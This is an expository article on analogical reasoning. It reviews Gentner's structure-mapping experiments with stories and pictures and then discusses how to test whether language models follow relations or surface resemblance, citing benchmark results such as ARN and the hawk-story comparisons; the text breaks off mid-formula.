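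The researchers put the four variants from each of the nine sets, 36 stories in all, into MAC/FAC's memory and used each base story as a cue. The program retrieved the literal match in seven of the nine sets, the surface match in four, the analogy in one and the events-only match in none. This is the same order as in people. The second stage normally ranks an analogy above a surface match, but it can rank only the stories that the first stage passes on.

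Gentner and colleagues suggest that it may be sensible for memory to work this way. Appearances are usually a good guide, since something that looks like a tiger probably is one. People also store so many memories that they might be reminded of far too many things if every shared relation could trigger a memory.

### Cross-mapping in children's stories

In the hawk stories, similar objects are either present or absent, but in a cross-mapping they are present and misleading. Gentner and Toupin (1985) tested cross-mappings with 72 children, half aged four to six and half aged eight to ten, in *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1986. Each child heard a story and acted it out with toys until they could do so without help. The experimenter then asked the child to act out the same story with three new toys as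 the characters.

In one story, a cat doesn't want its friend, a walrus, to play with anyone else. While the cat is away, a seagull visits with a wagon, and the walrus has a wonderful time. The cat comes back, loses its temper and jumps into the wagon, which rolls down a steep hill until the seagull rescues the cat. In the second performance, a seal plays the cat, a penguin plays the walrus, and a dog plays the seagull. The dog looks like the cat, so a child who goes by appearance will give the dog the cat's role instead of the seagull's.

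Gentner and Toupin varied the characters in the first performance and kept the second the same, so any difference in the second performance had to come from the story the child had learned.

| Role | First performance: look-alikes in the same roles | First performance: no look-alikes | First performance: look-alikes in different roles | Second performance, in every condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
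| Main character | Walrus | Lion | Cat | Seal |
| Friend | Seagull | Giraffe | Walrus | Penguin |
| Visitor | Cat | Camel | Seagull | Dog |

Gentner and Toupin also tested systematicity. Half the children heard that the main character was very jealous, and their story ended with a moral about the trouble that jealousy had caused. The other half heard that the character was very strong, and their story had no moral. The events in between were identical. They scored these events as six statements, each of which had to have the right characters doing the right things. Children didn't have to explain anything, so they wouldn't lose marks if they understood the story but couldn't put its point into words.

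Both age groups did best when look-alikes kept their roles, worse when the new toys looked like none of the old ones, and worst with the cross-mapping. Adding the jealousy and the moral improved the older children's performance (t(34) = 2.48, where t is the difference between groups relative to the variation among children) but made no significant difference to the younger children's (t(34) = 1.08). The older children's improvement was significant only in the cross-mapped stories. When they had the causal structure, they could transfer a story accurately whatever the toys looked like.

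Better memory for a well-organised story can't easily explain this. All the children had acted out the first version correctly moments before, and nearly all were still accurate when similar-looking characters kept the same roles, whether or not the story had a moral. The older children's remarks suggest that they used the causes of events to check which character played which role. One began to assign an event to the wrong character, then stopped and said that "it's the greedy one who got stuck in the well," because he had eaten too much.

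The experiment is weaker evidence that the age groups differed. The causal structure had a significant effect in one group and not in the other, but the difference between the two effects was not significant. Gentner and Toupin acknowledge in a footnote that the causal structure may have helped both groups.

### Why do older children follow relations more?

Other studies had similar results. Gentner and Rattermann (1991), in *Language and the career of similarity*, review evidence for a relational shift, in which children notice similarities between objects before similarities between relations. When researchers asked what "A cloud is like a sponge" means, five-year-olds gave answers such as "They're both round and fluffy." Adults answered that both store water and later give it back, and nine-year-olds gave a mix of both kinds of answer. The older participants might just have learned what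 people expect of a clever comparison. The story task helps here because a child can act out the correct plot without knowing what makes a good metaphor.

One explanation for the shift is that children gain knowledge. A child who doesn't yet understand how jealousy leads to trouble has no causal structure to carry over to the seal and the penguin. If so, the shift should come earlier in subjects that children know well. It should come at about the same age in every subject if it depends on a general stage of mental development instead.

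Gentner, Rattermann and colleagues (1995), in *Two Forces in the Development of Relational Similarity*, report that the age at which children start to use relational similarity varies. Four-year-olds know the human body well, and when asked where a tree's knee would be if it had one, they place it as accurately as adults do. Something similar happens even in infancy. In one study, babies watched salt being poured into and out of a container, then saw this repeated with a new container. At five and a half months, they looked longer when the new container merely looked different, but at ten and a half months, they looked longer when it resembled the first but seemed to have no bottom.

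Gentner and colleagues recognise that this evidence is not conclusive. The relations in one subject may be more complex than those in another, so a general growth in mental capacity could also produce shifts at different ages. Their more direct argument is that children who fail at a relational task can improve markedly when given more knowledge.

The rival explanation is that young children may know the relation but fail to resist the object that looks similar. *The development of analogy making in children* attributes this view to research on executive functions, the abilities people use to control their attention and hold back unwanted responses. Holding back a response is called inhibition, and it improves during childhood. In a cross-mapping, a child has to inhibit the obvious pairing of the dog with the cat to make the correct one.

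In *Children's Development of Analogical Reasoning*, Richland, Morrison and Holyoak (2006) gave children aged three to 14 analogy problems about pictured scenes. Even when children could identify the relevant relations, their performance depended on how complex the relations were and whether a scene contained a distracting object. Children who made mistakes tended to choose that object. Knowing the relation was therefore necessary but not enough. Knowledge and inhibition are compatible explanations, because knowing more helps children see a relation and being better able to resist distraction helps them act on it.

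Some of young children's errors come from association rather than resemblance. The psychologist Jean Piaget and his colleagues asked children to complete "bicycle is to handlebars as ship is to what?" with a picture. Nine-year-olds could choose the rudder, which steers a ship as handlebars steer a bicycle. Five-year-olds often chose something that goes with ships, such as a seagull.

### Cross-mapping in pictures

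Adults also often match by appearance, even though they understand what it means to give someone food and have had years to develop inhibition. In *Structural Alignment during Similarity Comparisons*, Markman and Gentner (1993) showed students eight pairs of pictures. In one pair, a man gives a woman food in the first picture, and a similar-looking woman gives food to a squirrel in the second. The experimenter pointed to the woman receiving food and asked which object in the other picture went with her. The other woman looks more like her, but the squirrel has the same role because it is also receiving food.

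Students who first rated how similar the two pictures were, on a scale from 1 to 9, chose by role 69% of the time, compared with only 42% for students who did not. The rating task included no mention of roles or relations. Markman and Gentner proposed that rating the pictures led students to align the two scenes, which made the matching roles stand out.

To test whether looking at the pictures for longer could explain the effect of rating similarity, Markman and Gentner had another group study each picture separately for five seconds, supposedly for a memory test. In a repeat of the experiment with 72 new students, one group rated how artistic the pictures were, which required attention but not comparison. Neither activity had the same effect as rating similarity.

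| What students did | Choices by role, first experiment | Choices by role, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Matched one object | 42% | 47% |
| Rated similarity, then matched one object | 69% | 69% |
| Studied the pictures separately, then matched one object | 44% | – |
| Rated artistic merit, then matched one object | – | 39% |
| Matched three objects | 60% | – |

The students who matched three objects also had to match the man. Nobody in the second picture looks like him, and only the woman with the squirrel shares his role. Anyone who had already matched the two women to each other would have to use her twice, which violates one-to-one correspondence. The increase from 42% to 60% fits this reasoning but fell just short of statistical significance.

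Markman and Gentner also gave descriptions of the two scenes to SME. It scored the mapping by role at 12.94 and the mapping that paired the women at 11.28. When they wrote the descriptions, they assumed that people represent the causal events in more depth than anything else in the picture, so the result partly reflects that assumption. But they could still use the scoring to make predictions and test them with new pictures. The preference for roles should weaken if the system of relations is less rich or if the objects have more attributes in common.

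To test the first prediction, the researchers drew pairs of patterned rugs in which an object's role was its place in a symmetrical design. When the design had at least nine objects and several axes of symmetry, rating the rugs' similarity raised the share of choices based on role from 14% to 61%. When it had only four objects, the share was 33% without the rating and 28% with it, which is not a significant difference. Comparison therefore increased role-based choices only when the design had enough structure to align.

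Researchers tested the second prediction with pairs of rows, each containing three objects that were symmetrical or changed steadily in size or colour. The middle circle in one row could look like an end circle in the other, so students could match it by appearance or by its role in the row. With plain circles and squares, students matched by role 9% of the time without comparing the rows first and 61% of the time after rating their similarity. With detailed drawings, such as globes and palm trees, they matched by role 22% of the time in both conditions, even though the pattern of relations was the same.

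In the rugs, an object's role depended on its place in the design, so students could have been matching objects by position. In some of the rows, the sizes or shades changed in opposite directions, so the object with the matching role was on the opposite side. Comparison still raised choices by role from 9% to 50% for these rows, so students weren't simply picking the object in the same place.

In the children's task and the picture task, resemblance and relations lead to different answers within a single comparison, so one answer shows which of them a person followed. The hawk stories require comparing answers for surface matches with answers for analogies, because a participant who recalls a base story from a surface match might also have recalled it from an analogy. But only the hawk experiments tested whether people could find a match in memory as well as judge it. Markman and Gentner's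 students had both pictures in front of them, and Gentner and Toupin's children had just rehearsed the story they were to transfer.

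## What would show that a language model relies on the surface?

A test of whether a language model follows relations or resemblance needs items on which the two lead to different answers. Jones, Kmiecik and colleagues (2022), in *Differential effects of semantic distance, distractor salience, and relations in verbal analogy*, wrote 60 verbal analogies, each with an easy and a misleading version. One is "tarantula is to spider as bee is to what?" The easy version offers "insect" and "yellow". "Insect" is correct because a bee is a kind of insect, as a tarantula is a kind of spider. But "insect" is also closer to "bee" than "yellow" is, judging by how words occur together in text, so someone who ignored the first pair would choose it too. The misleading version offers "insect" and "hive". "Insect" is still correct, but "hive" is closer to "bee".

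Replacing one wrong answer, while keeping the question and the right answer the same, turns an item on which two cues agree into one on which they conflict. A hive is associated with a bee but doesn't resemble it, so this item strictly sets the relation against association rather than surface similarity. The same method works for any cue a researcher can set against the relation, including shared objects and wording.

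### The surface cost

The simplest measure of reliance on resemblance compares accuracy in the two conditions:

surface cost = accuracy when resemblance and relations agree − accuracy when they conflict

Suppose that every item has two options. The figures below are invented.

| How the responder chooses | Accuracy, agree | Accuracy, conflict | Surface cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By relations only | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
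| By resemblance only | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| By guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Always the less similar option | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| By a mixture | 95% | 65% | 30 points |

The mixed responder follows relations on 60% of items, follows resemblance on 30% and guesses on the other 10%. When the cues agree, it gets 60 + 30 + 5 = 95% right. When they conflict, following resemblance always gives the wrong answer, so it gets 60 + 0 + 5 = 65%. The 30-point drop equals the share of items on which it follows resemblance. This holds only if the three shares are the same in both conditions, and they may not be if the conflict items are harder for some other reason.

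If a model is as accurate when surface and relational cues conflict as when they don't, this is evidence of relational thinking only when its accuracy is high, since guessing would also produce equal scores. The test needs items without a conflict too, because a model could get every conflict item right by choosing whichever option looked less similar.

In *ARN*, Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) present a short story that illustrates a proverb and ask which of two other stories has the same message. In the easiest condition, the right story also resembles the original in features such as characters, places and actions, and the wrong one does not. In the hardest, only the wrong story resembles the original in these features.

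| Responder | Agree | Conflict | Surface cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 91.4% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 29.1% | 64.9 points |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 84.3% | 1.0% | 83.3 points |

On the agreeing items alone, GPT-4 was within five points of people, and a program that only measured resemblance did fairly well. On the conflicting items, GPT-4 scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have favored the look-alikes. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

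The embedding program scored 1.0% partly because Sourati and colleagues used the same program to select right answers that were unlike the original story. The researchers also edited GPT-3.5 drafts to produce the right answers for the agreeing items, but took those for the conflicting items from a crowdsourced collection. Some of the gap in accuracy between the two conditions could reflect this difference in source instead of resemblance.

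### A choice model with two weights

The mixed responder above uses one cue at a time, but both cues could influence every choice. Gentner and Rattermann mention research in which people judging perceptual similarity seemed to treat shared attributes and shared relations as two separate pools. A choice model can give each pool its own weight:

score(i) = w_surface · Sᵢ + w_structure · Rᵢ

P(i) = e^score(i) / Σⱼ e^score(j)

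Sᵢ is how closely option i resembles the original case on the surface, and Rᵢ is how well its relations match the original's. The second line converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In the simplest version, S and R are each 1 for one option and 0 for the other. The right answer always has the matching relations. If it also has the resemblance, its score exceeds the other option's by w_structure + w_surface. If the wrong answer has the resemblance, the difference is w_structure − w_surface. The probability of a correct choice is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is that difference. Some invented weights give these results:

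| Structure weight | Surface weight | Accuracy, agree | Accuracy, conflict | Surface cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 27% | 68 points |
| 4 | 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The first three responders are equally accurate when the cues agree, though one ignores resemblance and another gives it twice the weight of structure. The second and fourth give resemblance the same weight, but misleading resemblance lowers the second's accuracy by 22 points and the fourth's by 4. A model can therefore lose less accuracy to misleading resemblance because it has become better at finding relations, even if resemblance influences it as much as before.

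A researcher can calculate the weights from the accuracies. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about 3 for 95% and 1 for 73%. The structure weight is half the sum of these log-odds, 2, and the surface weight is half their difference, 1.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, fitted a statistical model of this general kind to a different task. They asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?", where the first length has the larger number but the second has the larger unit. For each question, they measured how much more likely the language model was to give one answer than the other, then tested which cues predicted that preference. For one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and pairs of nearly equal length, the actual difference in length explained only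 2% of the variation. Two cues, which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit, explained 76%.

Fitted weights summarise a model's choices, but different internal processes could produce the same choices. Sasaki and colleagues therefore also altered the models' internal activity along directions linked to the two cues, and the answers shifted as expected.

### People have a surface cost too

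A model that is less accurate when surface similarity favors the wrong answer may still use relations. Gentner lists "object effects" among the hallmarks of human analogy, meaning that mapping is easier when corresponding objects are similar and harder when objects that don't correspond are similar. Jones and colleagues found that their 241 students were also less accurate when the wrong answer was closer in meaning to the third word.

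A neutral condition helps to show what produces the gap in accuracy between helpful and misleading look-alikes. Gentner and Toupin's story task included a neutral condition in which the new toys looked like none of the old ones. Accuracy with helpful look-alikes minus neutral accuracy measures how much resemblance helps, and neutral accuracy minus accuracy with misleading look-alikes measures how much it hurts. A model could have the same total gap as people but a different balance of help and harm.

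The informative comparison is between how much accuracy models and people lose on the same items when surface similarity conflicts with structure. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with the Stroop task, in which a person has to name a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different one. Conflict lowered people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5%, a drop of 5.1 points. Across 54 language models with downloadable weights, average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, a drop of 37.1 points, about seven times as large. The gap was much smaller for the models with at least 27 billion parameters. But the people saw coloured ink and had to respond quickly, while the models read colour labels with no time limit, so the gap may partly reflect the change of task.

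In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues avoided much of this problem by writing new analogies and giving them to both people and models. The best models matched people in several conditions but reacted differently to some distractors and changes in the task. The items by Jones and colleagues also allow a direct comparison between people and models, because researchers have since used them to test language models, as *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) notes.

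Models sometimes attend to structure more than people do. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) reports a creative task in which people and models drew on an unrelated concept, such as a pickle, for ideas. People tended to transfer the concept's surface features, while models tended to transfer its relations and functions, even when instructed to answer like a lazy human. Generating ideas is different from choosing the better of two analogies, but the result is a reason to measure human performance instead of assuming it.

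People may choose a misleading option because they failed to work out the relation, rather than because resemblance overrode it. *Various sources of distraction during analogical reasoning* found that, among healthy young adults, the most tempting wrong answers were words associated with the third term. But reasoning ability explained most of the differences in people's scores, and the researchers concluded that people chose these words mainly because they hadn't found the relation. A model might likewise fall back on resemblance only when it has found nothing better, and misleading options would lower its score by the same amount as if resemblance had overridden the relation.

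### Controls and the errors they prevent

A model may lose accuracy when the surface features of an analogy change. Whether that loss measures reliance on resemblance is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test's scores support claims about what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% presented evidence of their validity. Several of its recommendations apply to tests of analogy.

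| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Swap the order and labels of the options | The model prefers look-alikes, when it prefers the first option or the letter A. |
| Reword items without changing their objects or relations | The model responds to objects, when it responds to phrasing. |
| Match the options' lengths | The model found the better analogy, when it favoured a longer or shorter text. |
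| Score the items by embedding similarity | The model must have used relations, when resemblance was enough. |
| Write new items and keep them unpublished | The model worked out the answer, when it had learned it in training. |
| Check that the model understands the material | The model preferred resemblance to relations, when it had not grasped the relations. |
| Accept every valid answer | The model made an error, when it gave a good answer that the researcher had not expected. |
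| Avoid items that are too easy | Resemblance has no influence, when the scores had no room to show it. |

Models can strongly prefer one answer label. Hou and colleagues asked 51 models to choose between a low and a high wager, labelled A and B, then repeated the test with the labels swapped. Thirty of the models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever wager it stood for. In an analogy test where A is correct half the time in each condition, a model that always answered "A" would score 50% in both, so the test would show no effect of surface similarity.

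According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, structure-mapping theory implies that correspondences should stay the same when the phrasing changes. But rewording can change a story's emphasis, so people should read the reworded versions too.

When researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to whole answers, longer answers are at a disadvantage because each extra token lowers the answer's probability. Sasaki and colleagues used the average log-probability per token instead.

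Other shortcuts besides cosine similarity are worth checking. In one task, McGovern and colleagues looked for passages with parallel phrasing in Augustine's sermons. Ranking passages only by how close they were to the original passage in the text scored 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.89 for cosine similarity and 0.93 for the best classifier trained on embeddings. Parallel passages were usually close together, so a program could find them without any information about their meaning or form.

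A model that had memorised the test would answer correctly whether or not surface resemblance pointed to the right answer, so comparing the two kinds of item would not distinguish it from a model that relied only on relations. Bean and colleagues warn that even partial answers or closely related material in the training data can distort a score, and they recommend keeping some items back. Testers can also guard against memorisation with counterfactual variants, which keep a rule but replace its familiar material.

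Hou and colleagues checked whether models could do the Stroop task by requiring better-than-chance accuracy when the word and the colour agreed. But as they point out, a model could pass this check by reading the word it was supposed to ignore. A check of understanding has to use questions that a model can't answer from resemblance alone. For the story of Karla the hawk, a researcher could ask whether she offered her feathers before or after the hunter shot at her.

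An answer that differs from the answer key may still be valid. Petersen and colleagues note that if abc changes to abd, lmn could change to lmd as well as lmo, because "replace the last letter with d" is also a valid rule. Open-ended word analogies can also have several valid answers. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* gives the example "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?" Models answered "shock", which no person had suggested, and raters scored it 6.38, above the highest-rated human answer, "chaos", at 5.62. "Shock" would have been marked wrong under an answer key based on human responses. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a key.

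McGovern and colleagues began with items that had one analogous story and one other, but found them too easy to be useful, so they switched to ranking larger sets of stories. Researchers can also record the probability a model gives to each answer, which can show the influence of surface resemblance even when the model always chooses correctly.

Chance can also produce a difference in accuracy between conditions. With 100 independent items in each condition and accuracies of 95% and 73%, the difference is 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 32. Comparing the model with people adds the uncertainty in people's scores. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

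### Would different tests agree?

A single well-controlled test may still measure something specific to its format. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a model's capability as a construct, which researchers can't measure directly and have to infer from several tests. Scores on tests of the same capability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other things (discriminant validity).

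If reliance on resemblance is a general tendency, models that lose more accuracy on stories when surface resemblance is misleading should also lose more on word analogies. These losses should be more closely related to each other than to, for example, how well the models follow formatting instructions.

Hou and colleagues sorted 13 psychological tasks into five groups by ability, such as working memory and cognitive control, and tested whether a model's scores on some tasks in a group helped to predict its score on another. These groups had no reliable advantage over random groups of the same sizes. Much of the variation in scores was common to all kinds of task and closely related to model size. A larger model could therefore do better on several analogy tests because it had improved generally, without relying any less on surface resemblance.

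## Can language models tell an analogous story from a look-alike?

Gentner and colleagues wrote the story of Karla the hawk and its variants to separate shared objects from shared plots, which makes the stories an obvious first test for a language model. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave them to 54 students and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Later researchers found other ways to reach the right answer in those stories, and some built larger tests from new stories.

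### The hawk stories again

On each trial, a student read one of 18 base stories and two others, then said which of the two was the better analogy, or that they were equally good. In the near condition, the options were a literal match and a surface match, both with objects like those in the base story. For the Karla story, these were the eagle who gives away her feathers after the sportsman misses, and the eagle killed by a bolt carrying her own feathers. In the far condition, the options were an analogy and an events-only match, which for Karla were the two stories about Zerdia the country. Each student read nine base stories in each condition. GPT-3 compared the options for all 18 stories in both conditions, once in each order, for a total of 36 comparisons per condition.

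GPT-3 chose the story with the matching plot in 27 of the 36 near comparisons (75%) and 24 of the 36 far ones (67%). These counts follow from the p-values Webb and colleagues published, 0.0039 for near and 0.065 for far. The far result was not significantly better than guessing. The students were more accurate overall, and 15 of the 54 were right every time. An early version of GPT-4 made almost no mistakes in the near condition and got 27 of 36 right in the far one.

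These scores show whether a model uses the plot, but not whether surface resemblance can override it. Within each condition, the two options have the same characters and setting, so a model that compared only objects could not tell which was correct. A conflict item would make the model choose between the country that sells computers to its attacker and the eagle who dies by her own feathers. Webb and colleagues did not use that pairing, so their results don't measure how much surface resemblance lowers accuracy.

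GPT-3 could also choose correctly and give a poor reason. It explained its choice of the analogous country story by saying that in both stories a protagonist offers an antagonist something valuable in exchange for a promise of peace. That is also true of the story it rejected, in which Zerdia sells Gagrach a computer to get the same promise. The offer follows a failed attack only in the analogous story, but GPT-3 didn't mention this difference. Its explanation may not reflect how it chose, so the omission is only weak evidence that it missed the causal structure.

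The stories had also been in print for decades and were available in a downloadable collection of analogy materials. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial stories to complete and found no sign that it had memorised them. This check can detect word-for-word recall, but a model that can't recite the stories could still have learned from a discussion of the experiment which ones match.

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the radiation problem, in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. Given the problem alone, GPT-3 proposed injecting a radioactive source into the tumour. When the problem followed a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress along several roads, GPT-3 proposed the standard solution, which is to aim several weak rays so that they meet at the tumour. When two unrelated stories were added, it proposed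 the injection again, and it gave the standard solution only when prompted to consider the earlier stories, a reminder that people often need too.

GPT-3 could name the journal and year of the original study of this problem, so it was somewhat familiar with the problem. That familiarity probably doesn't fully explain its answers, because GPT-3 did not give the published solution when given only the problem, but did after reading lesser-known stories in place of the general's. The general's story could still have prompted GPT-3 to recall the solution, since accounts of the experiment usually describe the two together. These trials were informal, and Webb and colleagues did not measure how often each answer occurred.

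### Answer order and wording

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) noticed that GPT-4's accuracy in the earlier data depended on which option came first. They repeated the far comparisons with a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and with 240 people, who each answered six.

| Responder | Analogy listed first | Analogy listed second |
|---|---|---|
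| GPT-4, tested by Webb and colleagues | 89% | 61% |
| GPT-4, tested by Lewis and Mitchell | 100% | 72% |
| People | 78% | 78% |

In Lewis and Mitchell's test, GPT-4 answered correctly for all 18 stories when the analogy came first, but for only 13 when it came second. Its answers for the other five therefore depended on the order. This is a bias toward the first position rather than toward similar objects, and testing both orders keeps it from favouring either kind of story. But it suggests that GPT-4 only weakly favoured the matching plot for those five stories.

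Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that many of the analogies follow the base story sentence by sentence. In one base story, a mule sees some pears, thinks they are rotten and wants to find out, but they are too high to reach. In the analogy, a girl sees some records, thinks they look bad and wants to buy them to find out, but they are too expensive. In the events-only match, the girl wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. The analogy has nearly as many sentences as the base story, and they play the same roles in the same order. A reader could pick the analogy by matching its sentences to those of the base story, without working out what caused what.

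To remove this cue, Lewis and Mitchell rewrote each analogy, reducing Cindy's story to three sentences. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%. The analogies and their base stories have different objects, so this drop is evidence that GPT-4 relied on wording and sentence form rather than on surface similarity. People's accuracy also fell, from 78% to 70%, leaving them about as accurate as GPT-4.

Lewis and Mitchell caution that 18 stories are too few to establish whether GPT-4's accuracy fell more than people's did. GPT-4's fall was five more errors in 36 answers. Treating those answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from a 5-point rise to a 32-point fall. The rewriting also removed some detail, which may have made the plots harder to follow.

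### Embeddings on the same stories

*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) tested how often simple resemblance could identify the analogy in the 18 far comparisons. The researchers used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into an embedding, then calculated the cosine similarity between the base story and each option. The analogy was closer to the base story than the events-only match was in 14 of the 18 comparisons (78%), though often by very little. The students in the earlier study had scored 84.7%.

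On these stories, cosine similarity did about as well as the early GPT-4 and better than GPT-3. A likely reason is the sentence-by-sentence resemblance that Lewis and Mitchell found. A single similarity score doesn't pair up characters or events, so a model may also be able to score well above chance without doing so. BERT's scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how easy people found each story, which suggests that BERT and people got their answers in different ways.

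Inani and colleagues then gave the stories to four newer models, 100 times each, with the analogy first in half the trials. In a second version, the model wrote hints about the stories and then used those hints to choose.

| Model | Plain prompt | With its own hints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.4% | 91.5% |

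Without hints, the larger models matched people, and with hints they beat them. Some of the gain from hints could come from the order in which the stories were listed. The hint template puts the analogy first, the position GPT-4 had favoured, and the researchers may have kept that order throughout.

Even when models and people were equally accurate, they did not necessarily find the same stories difficult. Of eight correlations between models' and people's accuracy on individual stories, only one was significant, for GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt (r = 0.53). The best models made so few errors that there was little variation to correlate.

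One of the stories that models found much harder than people did is about Percy, a mockingbird who has sung all summer. He sings for a squirrel, hoping for some seeds, but she refuses because he sings badly. In the analogy, Sam gives his mother a present, hoping for a loan, but she refuses because the present is junk. In the events-only match, she tells him he has wasted his time while she worked.

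Inani and colleagues suggest that the models failed to track the reason for the refusal. Another possibility is that familiar fables led them to the wrong story. The events-only match has the moral of Aesop's fable about the ant who refuses to feed a grasshopper that sang all summer, and Percy's story begins much like that fable. Cindy's decision that the records are boring is also close to the fable of the fox and the sour grapes. Having the fables in its training data could therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it, but neither study tested this.

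### Stories that share a proverb

Sourati and colleagues built a larger test, ARN, from 2,500 short stories that crowdworkers had written to illustrate 250 proverbs. They counted two stories as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb. To measure resemblance, they had GPT-3.5 list each story's characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations, and compared the lists using embeddings. They called a wrong answer near if it resembled the base story in at least three of these five respects, and far otherwise.

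McGovern and colleagues illustrate the hardest kind of item with the proverb "Hindsight is always twenty-twenty." In the base story, a new chief executive rushes to buy a startup and later finds it is costing his company a fortune. In the right answer, someone looks back on burning the turkey by using too much oil. In the wrong answer, another new chief executive wants to change the chip in a laptop and realises the whole laptop will need to be redesigned.

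Sourati and colleagues paired near and far right answers with near and far wrong ones in every combination, which gave 1,096 items of four kinds. The first and last rows below are the agreeing and conflicting conditions, between which GPT-4's score drops by 64.9 points. The middle rows help show where that drop comes from.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | People | GPT-4 | Embeddings | UnifiedQA-11B |
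|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | 98.6% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 60.7% |
| Near | Near | 97.2% | 92.5% | 71.5% | 61.2% |
| Far | Far | 96.8% | 57.1% | 12.6% | 54.8% |
| Far | Near | 91.4% | 29.1% | 1.0% | 74.6% |

Making the wrong answer near instead of far lowered GPT-4's score by only 1.5 points when the right answer was near, but by 28 points when the right answer was far. Even when the wrong answer was far, GPT-4 scored 37 points lower with a far right answer than with a near one. Much of its trouble therefore came from failing to recognise an analogy that did not resemble the base story, even without a near wrong answer.

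Even in the items with two far answers, the wrong answer was usually more similar to the base story than the right one, because Sourati and colleagues had selected the far analogies for their low similarity to it. These items are therefore not a neutral condition, which is why embeddings scored only 12.6% on them.

UnifiedQA-11B, a smaller model trained to answer questions, did best of all the models on the conflicting items but much worse than GPT-4 on the agreeing ones. It scored 13.9 points higher on the conflicting items than on the agreeing ones. Sourati and colleagues attribute its performance to training in a format similar to the test's. But a model with a slight preference for the less similar story would show the same pattern, so its 74.6% on the conflicting items is not good evidence that it followed relations.

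Prompting made a large difference even in 2023. Sourati and colleagues gave the GPT models solved examples that named each story's proverb before giving the answer. The models' accuracy rose by up to 30 points on far analogies but fell somewhat on near ones. GPT-4's original score on far analogies therefore understated how well it could do with more guidance about which similarity mattered.

Sharing a proverb is also a weaker similarity than sharing a plot. A story about a rash purchase and one about a burnt turkey can both illustrate hindsight, even though the events within each story are causally connected in different ways. The human scores, which come from two research assistants who judged 120 items, show that people can tell which stories have the same message, but not that those stories have the same causal structure, which Gentner and colleagues controlled in the hawk stories.

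### Describing events more abstractly

If the details of a story mislead a model, removing them should help. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* by combining a language model with a simple form of structure-mapping. The language model splits each story into events and describes them more abstractly, so that "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload." A separate program then pairs the events of two stories one to one and scores the pairs by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The abstraction step is similar to tiered identicality, which recodes both racing after someone and texting someone as pursuing.

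The results below are for ARN and the model Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Near analogies | Far analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing events as written | 67% | 24% |
| Pairing abstract descriptions of events | 67% | 46% |
| Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step and choose | 79% | 42% |

Abstract descriptions nearly doubled accuracy on far analogies, to 46%, and did not change it on near ones. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. This fits the idea that names, settings and other details had been misleading the program. But accuracy on far analogies was still below the 50% expected from guessing, so removing details was not enough. The program also does not explicitly represent causal links between events, so it leaves out the part of the theory that explains why one system of relations should be preferred to another.

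Both methods did poorly on another set of questions, taken from a benchmark called StoryAnalogy, with four candidate stories per question. The best version of the program scored 46%, and Qwen3-8B alone scored at most 41%. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* cites StoryAnalogy scores of 85.7% for humans and 44.2% for an early version of ChatGPT.

### Ranking twenty stories

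Small models and early GPT models are a poor guide to what stronger models can do. In April 2026, McGovern and colleagues published results on ARN's stories for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. They removed badly written stories, which left 872. For each base story, they showed the model 20 other stories in random order and asked it to score how well each matched the base, from 0 to 10. Stories with the same proverb as the base story counted as correct matches.

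Their main measure, mean average precision, rewards a model for putting the right stories near the top of its ranking. If a set contains m right stories and the k-th of them has rank rₖ, the average precision is:

AP = (1/m) · Σₖ k / rₖ

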